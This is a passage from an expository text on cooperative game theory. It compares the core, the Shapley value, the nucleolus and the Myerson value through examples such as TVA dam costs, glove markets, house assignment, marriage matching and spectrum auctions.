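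Ransmeier had proposed the same test in 1942, before game theorists defined the core. Under his test, no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than a project built for it alone would cost. The TVA maintained that it based its allocation on judgment and not on any formula, an approach Ransmeier compared to a "trance method". According to Young, the TVA did use a formula and then rounded the results.

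Water engineers later refined that formula into the separable costs remaining benefits method. Each purpose pays what it would add if it came last. The purposes then divide the rest of the bill in proportion to how much more each would pay for a separate project. Heaney and Straffin (1981), in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, revisited the dams with tools such as the core and the nucleolus. On Ransmeier's figures, the methods give similar answers:

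| Method | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 117,829 | 100,757 | 193,999 |
| Nucleolus | 116,234 | 93,540 | 202,810 |
| Separable costs remaining benefits | 117,476 | 99,157 | 195,951 |

All three divisions are in the core. Here the nucleolus gives each purpose a third of the savings. The Shapley value gives power more than a third and flood control less, but the differences are small because most of the savings appear only when all three purposes join.

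### When the value is in the core

The Shapley division of the dams' costs is in the core because each purpose adds less cost the more purposes the system already serves. This makes the game convex in terms of savings, so every joining order gives a core division, in which the members of any coalition S together receive at least v(S). The Shapley value averages these divisions, so it also gives them at least v(S). Shapley proved in 1971 that the value of a convex game is always in the core.

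Without convexity, the Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. Young raises the TVA's total cost to 515,000, as if the full project had run over budget, and leaves the other costs unchanged. Each Shapley share rises by a third of the extra 102,416. Navigation and power are then charged 380,105 together, although a system for those two alone would cost 378,821. Flood control now adds 136,179 to the cost if it joins last but 117,274 if it joins power alone, so the game is no longer convex. The value leaves the core once the total passes about 513,100, while the core stays non-empty up to 519,647.

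The same happened in a study of water supply in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. Engineers put 18 municipalities into six groups and estimated the cost of every possible joint system. Under the Shapley value, three of the groups would pay 27.69 million crowns in total, although they could supply themselves for 27.26 million. Under the nucleolus, they would pay 25.67 million.

The gap between the core and the Shapley value is widest in games like the heads game, where player 1 can win a prize of 1 with either of two others. The only division in the core is (1, 0, 0), because only player 1 is indispensable. The Shapley value is (⅔, ⅙, ⅙). Player 2 gets ⅙ because it adds 1 only when it enters after player 1 and before player 3, which happens in one of the six possible orders.

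The core is a better prediction if players 2 and 3 will undercut each other until neither gets anything. The value may be the better guide for an arbitrator who wants to recognise that either of them could have completed the deal. The value also gives players 2 and 3 a reason to negotiate as one player, because they and player 1 can then win only together, and the pair gets half the prize instead of a third.

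### Objections to additivity

Serrano regards additivity as the axiom with the least ethical content, a mathematical convenience that keeps the calculation simple. Someone could accept that equal contributors deserve equal pay without thinking that the division in one game should affect the division in another.

One defence of additivity comes from accounting. Young notes that firms sort their joint costs into categories such as maintenance, interest and marketing. If an allocation rule is not additive, a division's total charge can depend on how the accountants define the categories. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could interpret Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to set internal prices.

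Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine a game's value even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are the games its smaller coalitions would play. Additivity then requires consistent treatment of the parts of one game, but not comparisons with unrelated situations.

Young's own answer, also from 1985, was to replace additivity with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if the player's contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises from one game to another. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry, so the dummy axiom is not needed.

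The proof again uses carrier games, this time by induction on the number of pieces in a game. With no pieces, every worth is 0 and everyone gets 0. Suppose the theorem holds for games with fewer pieces. If some piece does not involve player i, removing it leaves i's contributions unchanged, so i's payoff must be the same as in the smaller game, where it equals the Shapley value by assumption. The remaining players belong to every piece, so they are interchangeable and split what is left equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

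Without strong monotonicity, a rule for dividing a firm's overhead among its divisions could raise a manager's charge even though she had lowered the cost of every group that includes her division. Some rules can also lower a participant's charge when the total cost rises and nothing else changes. If the Skåne project had cost 4 million crowns more, the nucleolus would have cut one group's bill by 0.49 million. If the TVA's enlarged total of 515,000 had grown by another 3,000, the separable costs method would have lowered power's share by 169. The Shapley value would have divided either overrun equally.

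However, Young proved that with five or more players, no rule can always choose a core division when one exists and also guarantee that a coalition's members never pay less when its cost rises. An authority that fears groups will leave may prefer the nucleolus, while one that revises its charges each year may prefer the Shapley value. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, compare the choice to picking a statistical test, which depends on the case and on the properties one values most.

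### Symmetry and the choice of players

Symmetry requires equal treatment of players who are alike in the characteristic function, even if they differ in other ways. In the water game, B and C each save 5, although a plant of its own would have cost B 30 and C 50. If C is much larger, its residents save less per head, and they may consider that unfair.

Tijs and Driessen mention weighted versions of the value that give some orders of joining more weight than others. The modeller can also give each player a weight and divide each carrier game in proportion to the weights instead of equally. If the weights in the water game are the costs of separate plants (20, 30 and 50), A gets 4 of the 10 that A and B save together and about 2.9 of the 10 that A and C save together, so the division is about (6.9, 6, 7.1). Weights can reflect size or need, but the players have to agree on them first because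 the axioms do not determine them.

The result also depends on who counts as a player. Young describes a mathematician who flies from Washington to give lectures in New York, Boston and Chicago. One trip to all three cities costs $540. A separate trip costs $120 to New York, $180 to Boston and $420 to Chicago, and a trip to two cities costs $180 for New York and Boston, $480 for New York and Chicago, and $510 for Boston and Chicago. If the players are the three sponsors, the Shapley value charges New York $60, Boston $105 and Chicago $375. If each lecture is a player, and there are two in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, the cities' total charges become $52, $123 and $365. Symmetry holds in both cases, but it requires equal treatment of sponsors in the first and of lectures in the second.

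### Computing the value

For each player, the formula has one term for every coalition the player could join. A player has 4 terms in a three-player game and 536,870,912 in a 30-player game. The modeller also has to know the worth of each coalition. The 18 municipalities of Skåne could form 262,143 coalitions, each of which had to be costed, so the engineers merged the municipalities into six groups, which left 63 coalitions.

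Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, note that the value is hard to compute even in weighted voting games, where a short list of votes describes all the worths. The value is easy to compute in some other games, such as those like the water game, in which each pair of players has a fixed joint worth and a coalition earns the total of its pairs. Each pair is then a carrier game, so a player's value is half the total worth of their pairs.

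Ryzák and Kroupa introduce a class of games based on how players rate each other. A coalition earns the ratings that its members give one another, plus, for each member, the lowest rating that anyone outside gives that member. Suppose players 1 and 2 rate player 3 at 0.2 and 0.8, and there are no other ratings. Player 3 is worth 0.2 alone and 1 with either or both of the others. The only division in the core gives player 3 everything, whereas the Shapley value is about (0.13, 0.13, 0.73). These games break up into few carrier games, so the Shapley value is quick to compute even with many players.

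The Shapley value is also easy to calculate for runway charges. The cost of a runway depends on the largest aircraft that uses it, so each type of aircraft adds an extra cost to what smaller ones require. By additivity, each extra cost can be divided separately, and the value splits it equally among all landings by aircraft that need it. Birmingham airport had 13,572 landings in 1968–69, and a runway for the smallest type cost £65,899 a year, so each landing's share of that cost was £4.86. Only the 22 landings by Boeing 707s required the last £2,236, which added about £102 to each and brought their fee to £162.24 per landing.

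When a game has no such structure, the modeller can estimate the value by drawing random orders of the players and averaging what each player adds. If every contribution is between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that a player's estimate is off by more than ε after m orders is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 18,445 orders, a player's estimate is within 0.01 of the true value with at least 95% probability, however many players there are.

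An error of 0.01 is too large when the shares are tiny. In an assembly of 1,000 members with one vote each, a member's share is 0.001. For an error of at most 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 184 million orders. Bernstein's inequality, which takes into account how rarely one member decides a vote, gives only about 760,000. Sampling helps less when each coalition's worth takes a lot of work to estimate. In Skåne, every coalition that came up in a random order would have required its own estimate of pipes and pumping stations.

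## Applying the model to markets

Markets are easier to model than the water supply of Skåne, because the worth of each group follows from what its members own and how much they value it. Traders who deal only with one another can rearrange their goods among themselves, and the group's worth is the largest total value they can reach by doing so. Kaneko and Wooders write it as

v(S) = max Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ = Σ ωᵢ.

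Here ωᵢ is what trader i starts with, xᵢ is what i ends up with, uᵢ(xᵢ) is what xᵢ is worth to i in money, and the sums run over the members of S. Payments between members cancel out, so they do not appear.

### Prices and the core

Suppose three households heat with wood, and each values x loads at 12x − x² dollars, for x up to 6. Household 1 owns 6 loads and the others own none. Each extra load is worth less than the one before, so a group gets the most from its wood by sharing it equally.

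| Group | Loads each | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Household 1 alone | 6 | 36 |
| Household 2, household 3, or both | 0 | 0 |
| Household 1 and one other | 3 | 54 |
| All three | 2 | 60 |

A price is competitive if the traders together want to buy exactly as much as they want to sell at that price. Here it is $8 a load. A household with x loads values a little more wood at 12 − 2x dollars per load, which equals $8 when x is 2. Each household therefore wants 2 loads, and the 6 loads are just enough. Household 1 keeps wood worth $20 and sells the rest for $32, which gives it $52. The others each pay $16 for wood worth $20 and gain $4.

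The division (52, 4, 4) is in the core. Households 1 and 2, for example, get 56 together and could make only 54 on their own. Payoffs at competitive prices are always in the core. Let p be the competitive price, and suppose the members of S leave and redistribute their goods to maximize their total utility, with member i receiving yᵢ. Member i could have bought yᵢ in the full market and chose something at least as good, so i's payoff there is at least uᵢ(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ − ωᵢ). When we add this up over the members of S, the payments p(yᵢ − ωᵢ) sum to zero, because the members only rearranged goods they already owned. Their total payoff in the full market is therefore at least Σ uᵢ(yᵢ), which is v(S).

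Any group of traders in a market forms a smaller market with its own competitive prices. So the core is non-empty for the full set of traders and for every group within it. Games with this property are called totally balanced. Shapley and Shubik (1968) proved in *On Market Games* that, conversely, every totally balanced game comes from a market. They assumed that goods are perfectly divisible and that an extra unit of a good is never worth more than the one before.

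To prove the converse, they built a market for any game, in which the players trade their own time. A coalition produces in proportion to the time its members give it, as with the balanced weights, and a bundle of different people's time is worth the most that anyone could produce with it. This market reproduces the original worths if the game is totally balanced. Otherwise, some group can produce more than its original worth by spreading its time over several coalitions.

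For example, suppose that any two of players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, any three players are worth 1, and all four are worth 2, while player 4 with any one other player is worth nothing. The division (½, ½, ½, ½) is in the core. But players 1, 2 and 3 by themselves play a small version of the 300 game, whose core is empty, so no market of this kind produces these worths. The three hospitals sharing an X-ray machine fail the test for a similar reason, because they cannot buy half a machine.

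The characteristic function also does not determine a market's prices, although it does determine the core. In the firewood market, households 2 and 3 can each receive anything from 0 to 6 in the core, but only a payoff of 4 is competitive. Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, showed that for any division in the core, some market with the same characteristic function has that division as its only competitive outcome.

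### Buying and selling houses

Houses are not divisible, so the theorem about market games does not apply to them directly. Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The Assignment Game I*, studied a market in which each seller has one house and each buyer wants one. Suppose two sellers place no value on their own houses, A and B, and two buyers value them as follows:

| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 6 |
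| Buyer 2 | 8 | 3 |

If buyer 1 takes house A and buyer 2 takes house B, the total is 13. If they swap, the total is 14, so the best matching gives house A to buyer 2, even though buyer 1 values it more. Buyer 1 loses 4 by taking B instead of A, while buyer 2 would lose 5.

Let a and b be the prices of the two houses. At these prices each buyer must be content with the house they get:

- Buyer 1 prefers B, or is indifferent, if 6 − b ≥ 10 − a, so a is at least b + 4.
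- Buyer 2 prefers A, or is indifferent, if 8 − a ≥ 3 − b, so a is at most b + 5.

Buyer 2 will not pay more than 8 for house A, and no seller accepts a negative price. The lowest prices that meet all these conditions are (4, 0), and the highest are (8, 4).

| Prices of A and B | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller of A | Seller of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (8, 4) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

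These prices describe the whole core. A larger group gains nothing beyond what it would get by splitting into buyer–seller pairs, so a division is in the core if the four players share 14, nobody gets less than 0, and each possible pair together gets at least what the house is worth to that buyer. In terms of prices, the conditions on pairs are the two inequalities above and the requirement that each buyer and seller who trade share exactly the value of their house. Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of such a market is never empty, because the smallest total payoff that satisfies the conditions on every pair always equals the value of the best matching.

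The model allows side payments between any players, but here the only payments are the prices buyers pay for houses. Buyer 2 and the seller of A must together get at least 8, buyer 1 and the seller of B must together get at least 6, and only 14 is available. The pairs therefore get exactly 8 and 6, and no money passes between them.

Both buyers do best at the same prices, (4, 0), and both sellers do best at (8, 4). Shapley and Shubik proved that this happens in every market of this type. Given two price lists in the core, taking the lower price for each house gives another list in the core, so the buyers can always agree on which core prices they like best. In the example, the two prices can rise together by 4, but the difference between them can vary only from 4 to 5. The core largely determines how the buyers compare with one another, but it leaves open much of what they pay the sellers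 as a group.

The Shapley value divides the 14 differently, giving about 4.08 to buyer 1, 2.58 to buyer 2, 5.08 to the seller of A and 2.25 to the seller of B. Buyer 2 and the seller of A together get 7.67 from a sale worth 8, so they have to pay 0.33 to the other pair. The payment reflects what they gain from the other pair's presence, since the seller of A has a second interested buyer and buyer 2 has another house to turn to. But they would do better to trade only with each other and keep the full 8.

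### Traders who affect the price without trading

Shapley and Shubik used an older example to show what the core leaves out. In 1891, the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described a market with eight sellers and ten buyers of identical horses. The sellers value a horse at $10, $11, $15, $17, $20, $21.50, $25 and $26, and the buyers at $30, $28, $26, $24, $22, $21, $20, $18, $17 and $15.

The traders' combined gain is largest, at $57, when the five most eager buyers get the horses of the five most eager sellers. In the core, all five horses sell at one price, between $21 and $21.50. Below $21 the sixth most eager buyer would also want a horse, and above $21.50 the sixth most eager seller would also offer one.

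The sixth buyer gets nothing in the core, but his interest keeps the price from falling below $21. If he left, the lower limit would drop to $20, so the sellers have a reason to pay him to stay. The fifth buyer could instead ask the other buyers to pay him to leave. He gains at most $1 from buying a horse. If he left, the traders' total gain would fall by only $1, but the price would drop to between $20 and $21. The first four buyers could give him 50 cents each to stay away, and the $2 total would be more than he could gain by trading.

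Such deals do not affect the core, because the worth of a coalition includes only what its members can earn together, not what they can prevent others from earning. The eight sellers together could stop all trade, but their coalition is worth 0, so the core requires only that they not lose money. Shapley and Shubik concluded that the core is not a satisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining.

### A million left gloves

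The core and the Shapley value differ greatly in a simpler market. Each player owns one glove, a matching pair is worth 1, and a single glove is worth nothing. In the version from Myerson's textbook, 1,000,000 players own a left glove and 1,000,001 own a right one.

The core contains a single division, which gives every left owner 1 and every right owner 0. All the players together can make 1,000,000 pairs, and they can still do so if any one right owner leaves. Since the others can earn the same total without that player, the player gets 0 in the core. If two more left owners join the market, the same argument applies to the left owners, so each left owner gets 0 and each right owner gets 1.

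A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds when the players enter a room in random order. A left owner adds 1 if more right owners than left owners are already inside, and otherwise adds nothing. By the time half the players have entered, the numbers of left and right owners inside typically differ by several hundred by chance. One surplus right glove therefore makes almost no difference, and left owners get about 0.5004 each and right owners about 0.4996.

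Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asymptotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, worked out how large a surplus has to be before it matters. Divide the surplus of right gloves by the square root of the number of players, and call the result u. As the market grows with u held fixed, a left owner's value approaches

1 − (1/√(2π)) ∫₀^∞ [x² / (u² + x²)] e^(−x²/2) dx.

This equals ½ when u is 0 and rises towards 1 as u grows. The last three rows of this table use the formula.

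| Left owners | Right owners | Value for a left owner | Value for a right owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Once right gloves exceed left gloves by 1%, the core and the Shapley value are nearly the same. They differ when the market is close to balance. Liggett and colleagues argue that the value is the better forecast there, because they find it preposterous that two extra sellers in a market of two million could make the price collapse.

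The case for the core rests on undercutting, as in the heads game. Right owners who would be left without a partner keep accepting less until the price of a right glove reaches 0. This assumes that everyone hears of every offer, that switching costs nothing, and that right owners do not organise. If they paid two of their number to throw their gloves away, right gloves would become scarcer than left gloves, and the core would give each of the remaining 999,999 right owners 1 instead of 0.

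The value is almost as stable as the core. It gives a left owner and a right owner together about half a millionth less than 1, so they could gain only that much by leaving to trade as a pair, and no larger group can gain more per head. Even a tiny cost of finding a new partner would outweigh that gain. However, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 would be almost as hard to upset, so near-stability is not a reason to expect an even split. A surplus of one glove in two million is very little help in predicting the price, and one half is a reasonable guess for lack of better information. With a surplus of 10,000, undercutting becomes a serious threat, and the core is a good guide.

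### Markets with many traders of each kind

In many large markets the two solutions do not conflict. Suppose the firewood market has k copies of each household, so that k owners with 6 loads each face 2k buyers. The competitive price is still $8, but the core shrinks and the Shapley value moves.

| Copies | Value for an owner | Value for a buyer | Upper limit on a buyer's payoff in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
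| 1 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 51.40 | 4.30 | 4.14 |
| 100 | 51.88 | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| Competitive payoff | 52 | 4 | 4 |

The upper limit is what the rest of the market would lose if one buyer left, since the others would not agree to pay that buyer more. With ten copies, the value gives buyers slightly more than this limit, so it lies just outside the core. The other 29 households could gain only 16 cents in total by excluding one buyer, or about half a cent each.

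Wooders and Zame (1987), in *Large Games: Fair and Stable Outcomes*, proved that for any small amount ε, if a game is large enough and has many players whose characteristics are close to one another, no coalition can improve on the Shapley value by more than ε for each of its members. The theorem applies to trade and to any other game in which the players' characteristics determine what each group can do.

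For markets, the value also approaches a competitive outcome. Shapley proved this in 1964 for repeated copies of an economy in which people trade divisible goods and money. Hart states the general principle in *Measure-Based Values of Market Games*. In a perfectly competitive economy, every value division is competitive, and if the economy is smooth enough, every competitive division is also a value division. Smooth means roughly that a small change in the goods available causes only a small change in what an extra unit is worth. The firewood market is smooth, so it has one competitive price and the value can approach only one outcome.

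The glove market is not smooth, because an extra right glove is worth 1 if right gloves are scarce and 0 if they are plentiful. When there are as many left gloves as right gloves, any price from 0 to 1 is competitive, and the value gives a price of ½. Luo, Pérez-Castrillo and Sun (2024), in *The equilibrium-value convergence for the multiple-partners game*, proved that as a market like the one for houses is copied more times, its value always approaches a competitive outcome, even if each trader can have several partners. If the traders on each side can be ranked, and pairing the best with the best produces the most, the limit lies halfway between the buyers' favorite competitive outcome and the sellers' favorite.

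A limit theorem does not show how quickly the limit becomes a good approximation. If we kept replicating everyone in Myerson's glove market, the Shapley value would eventually approach the core division, which gives 1 to each left-glove owner and 0 to each right-glove owner. By the formula of Liggett and colleagues, it would take about a hundred million copies of the market's two million players before each left-glove owner got 0.99.

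### Estimating the gains from marriage

The theory so far predicts who trades with whom from what each pair is worth. Economists who study marriage can usually see who married whom but not what the couples gained. *Who Marries Whom and Why* (Choo and Siow, 2006) uses transferable utility to work backwards from the matches to the gains.

Group men and women into types, for instance by age. Let μᵢⱼ be the number of marriages between men of type i and women of type j, μᵢ₀ the number of single men of type i, and μ₀ⱼ the number of single women of type j. Marriage brings such a man an average gain αᵢⱼ over staying single and the woman a gain γᵢⱼ, and the man transfers τᵢⱼ to the woman, where a negative τᵢⱼ means that she transfers to him. Individuals also have their own tastes. With a standard assumption about how these tastes vary, people's choices give

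ln(μᵢⱼ / μᵢ₀) = αᵢⱼ − τᵢⱼ and ln(μᵢⱼ / μ₀ⱼ) = γᵢⱼ + τᵢⱼ.

Nobody records τᵢⱼ, which may take the form of housework or a say in where to live. But if utility is transferable, what one partner gives up the other receives, so adding the two equations removes it:

ln(μᵢⱼ² / (μᵢ₀ μ₀ⱼ)) = αᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ.

The left side can be calculated from counts of married and single people alone. Suppose there are 500 men and 200 women and 100 couples marry, leaving 400 single men and 100 single women. The ratio inside the logarithm is 100² / (400 × 100) = 0.25. If the number of men falls to 200 and the gains stay the same, the formula predicts about 67 marriages, so the share of women who marry drops from a half to a third. The share drops because men are scarcer, but someone looking only at women's marriage rates might conclude that marriage had become less attractive.

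Choo and Siow applied the model to the United States in 1971/72 and 1981/82 and found that the gains to marriage for young adults fell substantially over the decade. To estimate how much legal abortion contributed, they included state of residence in each person's type and compared the changes in states that had legalised abortion before the Supreme Court did so nationally in 1973 with the changes in other states. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Legal abortion lowers the gains to marriage* (2006), the partial legalisation can explain up to 20% of the fall in gains among young adults. Regressions of marriage rates had given contradictory answers to the same question, depending on whether researchers used the rates for men or for women.

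These estimates depend on the assumption about individual tastes. In *Cupid's Invisible Hand*, Galichon and Salanié (2022) showed that the method works for any known distribution of tastes, and gave formulas that recover the joint gains and each type's average payoff from the observed matches. They also proved that the matching people reach maximizes the sum of the gains from pairing types that suit each other and the gains from letting individuals follow their own tastes.

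One set of marriage counts is not enough to test whether utility is transferable. The model has one unknown gain for each combination of types and one marriage count to match it, so it fits any data with some couples and some single people of every type. A test needs more, such as counts from several marriage markets known to have the same gains.

Labour markets need a richer model because a firm hires many workers. Luo and colleagues trace such models, with payments between partners, to Vincent Crawford and Elsie Knoer in 1981 and Alexander Kelso and Crawford in 1982. Researchers have since used versions with several partners on both sides to study how venture capitalists match with biotech and medical firms, and to plan public transport platforms that combine several operators. The core can be empty in these markets if one partner is useful only with another, as when a firm needs both a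 pilot and a navigator.

### Selling spectrum in packages

When governments auction radio spectrum to phone companies, a licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also has the neighbouring one. Many auctions therefore let companies bid on packages of licences. The auctioneer must then decide what the winners pay, and one option is to choose payments that put the outcome in the core.

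Suppose a government sells two licences, North and South. A national company bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either licence alone. One local company bids 8 for North and another bids 8 for South. The local companies win because their bids total 16, which is more than 10.

Under the Vickrey rule, each winner pays what the other bidders lose because of that winner's presence. The licences would be worth 10 to the other bidders without the North company and are worth 8 to them with it, so the North company pays 2. The South company also pays 2. In the house market above, the rule produces the buyers' best core prices, 4 for house A and 0 for house B. In the spectrum auction it raises only 4, although the national company was ready to pay 10. The government and the national company could both do better by dealing with each other, so the result is outside the core.

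A core-selecting auction raises the winners' payments just enough to prevent this. Here the two locals must pay at least 10 between them. The usual rule takes the smallest sufficient total and splits it so that the payments are as close as possible to the Vickrey payments, which gives 5 each. Robert Day and Paul Milgrom argue for such auctions in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (2008).

The disadvantage of the core rule is that bidders can gain by bidding less than their true value. Under the Vickrey rule, the North company's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Under the core rule, it can bid 6 instead of 8 and still win. The Vickrey payments then become 2 for North and 4 for South, and the closest payments that total 10 are 4 and 6, so North pays 1 less and South pays 1 more. If both locals underbid and each bids 4, the national company wins with its bid of 10, and the licences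 go to a company that values them less. Day and Milgrom showed that the core-selecting rules that charge winners the least also give them the least reason to misstate their values.

Switzerland used a package auction with core pricing in 2012 to sell its mobile frequencies for about 996 million francs. Orange and Sunrise each won 160 megahertz, in different mixes of bands, but Orange paid about 155 million francs and Sunrise about 482 million. Swisscom, the third winner, paid about 360 million for 255 megahertz. Payments this uneven are consistent with the core, because each winner's payment depends on what the other companies bid for the same frequencies, and the core conditions do not require equal prices for similar packages.

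## Dividing gains when only linked players can cooperate: the Myerson value

In the markets above, any trader could approach any other, but often two people can do business only through a third. *CO-values* (Casajus and Kohl, 2013) gives the example of a left glove and a right glove that are worth 1 as a pair, whose owners can sell them only through an agent. The agent owns no glove and adds nothing to the worth of any group, so the Shapley value gives each owner ½ and the agent 0, even though the owners cannot sell the pair without the agent.

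Myerson's 1977 paper *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* models such cases by adding a communication graph to the characteristic function. Links in the graph show which pairs of players can deal with each other directly. In the glove sale, the two owners are each linked only to the agent.

### The graph-restricted game

Two players are connected if a chain of links leads from one to the other. In a network L, the members of a group S may all be connected, or they may fall into several connected parts. Only links between members of S count, because outsiders may refuse to pass on offers. The graph-restricted game gives each group the sum of the worths of its connected parts:

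vᴸ(S) = Σ v(T),

where the sum runs over the connected parts T of S. The connected parts of the whole player set are called the components of the network.

In the glove sale, the two owners without the agent form two separate parts with one glove each, so together they are worth 0. A group now earns 1 only if it contains all three players, so the Shapley value of the restricted game gives each of them ⅓. If all players are linked to each other, every group is connected and the restricted game is the same as the original.

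### Two requirements

Myerson's paper looks for a rule that assigns payoffs to the players in every possible network and meets two requirements:

- **Component efficiency.** The members of each component share exactly its worth.
- **Fairness.** Adding a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount.

These are enough to work out the payoffs in the 300 game, where any two of the three players, or all three, can share 300.

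| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the only link is between players 1 and 2, they share 300. Without the link, each would get 0. Fairness requires them to gain equally from it, so each gets 150.

Now add the link 1–3, and call the new payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃. Without the link 1–3, player 1 would get 150 and player 3 would get 0, so fairness requires x₁ − 150 = x₃. The same argument for the link 1–2 gives x₁ − 150 = x₂. Since the three payoffs add up to 300,

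x₁ + 2(x₁ − 150) = 300,

and x₁ = 200. With all three links, fairness makes every pair of players equal, so each gets 100.

Fairness requires that a link change the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount, but their combined gain can differ from what the link adds to the total. For example, adding the link 1–3 leaves the total at the 300 that players 1 and 2 were already sharing, yet players 1 and 3 gain 50 each and player 2 loses 100.

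### Why only one rule is possible

Myerson proved that in every game and every network only one rule meets both requirements. Suppose there were two such rules, φ and ψ.

1. In a network without links, each player is a separate component and gets v({i}) under both rules, so the rules agree.
2. If they disagree anywhere, choose a network L with as few links as possible in which they do. Take any link in L, between players i and j say, and let M be the network without it. The rules agree in M.
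3. By fairness, φᵢ(L) − φⱼ(L) = φᵢ(M) − φⱼ(M). The same holds for ψ, and the right-hand sides are equal because the rules agree in M. Therefore φᵢ(L) − ψᵢ(L) = φⱼ(L) − ψⱼ(L).
4. Any two linked players thus have the same gap between their payoffs under φ and under ψ. Following the links from player to player, everyone in a component has the same gap.
5. Both rules pay each component exactly its worth, so the gaps in a component add up to zero. Since they are all equal, each is zero, and the rules agree in L after all.

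The Shapley value of the graph-restricted game meets the requirements, and economists now call this rule the Myerson value.

The Myerson value is component efficient because the restricted game is the sum of one game for each component, in which a group earns only what its members in that component can earn. Players outside the component add nothing to that game and get nothing from it, so the component's members share its whole worth. By additivity, each player's payoff in the restricted game is the sum of their payoffs in these games. If the members of each component are all linked to one another, the rule amounts to applying the Shapley value to each component separately, as Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had proposed in 1974.

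The proof of fairness uses the difference game vᴸ − vᴹ, which gives the amount that the link between i and j adds to each group's worth. This amount is zero for any group that lacks i or j, so the two players are interchangeable in the difference game, and by symmetry the Shapley value gives them equal amounts. By additivity, that amount is what each of them gains from the link.

Averaging player 1's contribution over all orders of joining also gives 200. In the network with links 1–2 and 1–3, players 2 and 3 earn nothing without player 1 because they are not linked to each other. Player 1 therefore adds 300 when entering second or third, which happens in two-thirds of the orders.

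### What a new link does to the players

In a superadditive game, no player loses by gaining a link, a property Myerson's paper calls stability. The difference game explains this too. For a group that contains both i and j, the link either changes nothing or merges two connected parts into one, and by superadditivity the merged part is worth at least as much as the two parts separately. Player i therefore never adds a negative amount in the difference game, so i cannot lose from the link.

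Without superadditivity, a link can hurt both players. Casajus and Kohl use a game in which every group is worth 1. Two players without a link earn 1 each, but if they link, they form a single component worth 1 and get ½ each.

Stability covers only the two players a link joins. When players 2 and 3 form the last link in the 300 game, they gain 50 each and player 1 loses 100. Casajus and Kohl prove that in a superadditive game no other player gains more from a new link than the two it joins. *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* reports that, under the Myerson value, the network with all possible links is stable in many games that are not superadditive.

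### When one partner has better alternatives

Myerson's 1991 textbook also discusses the apex game, which has one big player and four small ones. A group is worth 1 if it contains the big player and at least one small player, or if it contains all four small players. Every other group is worth 0.

If all five can deal with one another, the big player adds 1 to the group except when entering first or last, so the Shapley value gives the big player ⅗ and each small player ⅒. If the only link is between the big player and one small player, those two earn 1 together. Both would get 0 without their link, so the Myerson value gives each ½.

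This split is hard to accept if the big player could have chosen any of the other small players instead. The partner's only alternative was to bring together all four small players. Guillermo Owen's value for games with unions, also from 1977, takes such alternatives into account. A union is a group of players who have agreed to bargain together. Here the big player and the partner form a union, and the other three stay separate. The players again enter a room in random order, but members of a union enter consecutively. The pair is equally likely to find zero, one, two or three other small players already there.

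- If it finds one or two, the big player always adds the 1, whether entering before or after the partner.
- If it finds none, whichever of the pair enters later adds the 1.
- If it finds all three, whichever of the pair enters earlier adds the 1.

The big player therefore gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

| Rule | Big player | Partner | Each other small player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, everyone linked | ⅗ | ⅒ | ⅒ |
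| Myerson value, one link | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Owen's value, one union | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |

Which rule to use depends on why the pair deals only with each other. If the big player cannot reach the others, it has no alternative partners, and ½ is reasonable. If the two have agreed to act together, ¾ better reflects what each could do elsewhere.

### Networks that the players could have formed

Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, also objects to fairness for this reason. His main criticism is that the Myerson value depends on the links in place and on what would happen without some of them, but not on links that the players could have formed instead.

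Two situations adapted from Jackson's examples share the network with links 1–2 and 1–3. In the 300 game, any link produces 300, so player 2 or player 3 could replace player 1 in the middle. In the other situation, player 1 has a skill that the others lack, so any network in which players 2 and 3 are linked produces nothing. The Myerson value is (200, 50, 50) in both situations, even though player 1 is indispensable only in the second.

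Jackson proposes finding the most that each group could produce with any network among its members, then applying the Shapley value to those worths. When player 1 has the special skill, the payoffs are still (200, 50, 50). In the 300 game, they become 100 each, because players 2 and 3 could have earned 300 by linking to each other.

Jackson's rule suits players who are still deciding which links to form. It is less suitable when links are hard to replace, as with pipelines or long-standing business relationships. It also pays players who have no links. If the only link in the 300 game is between players 1 and 2, the rule gives player 3 a third of the money, and it is not clear why the other two would pay.

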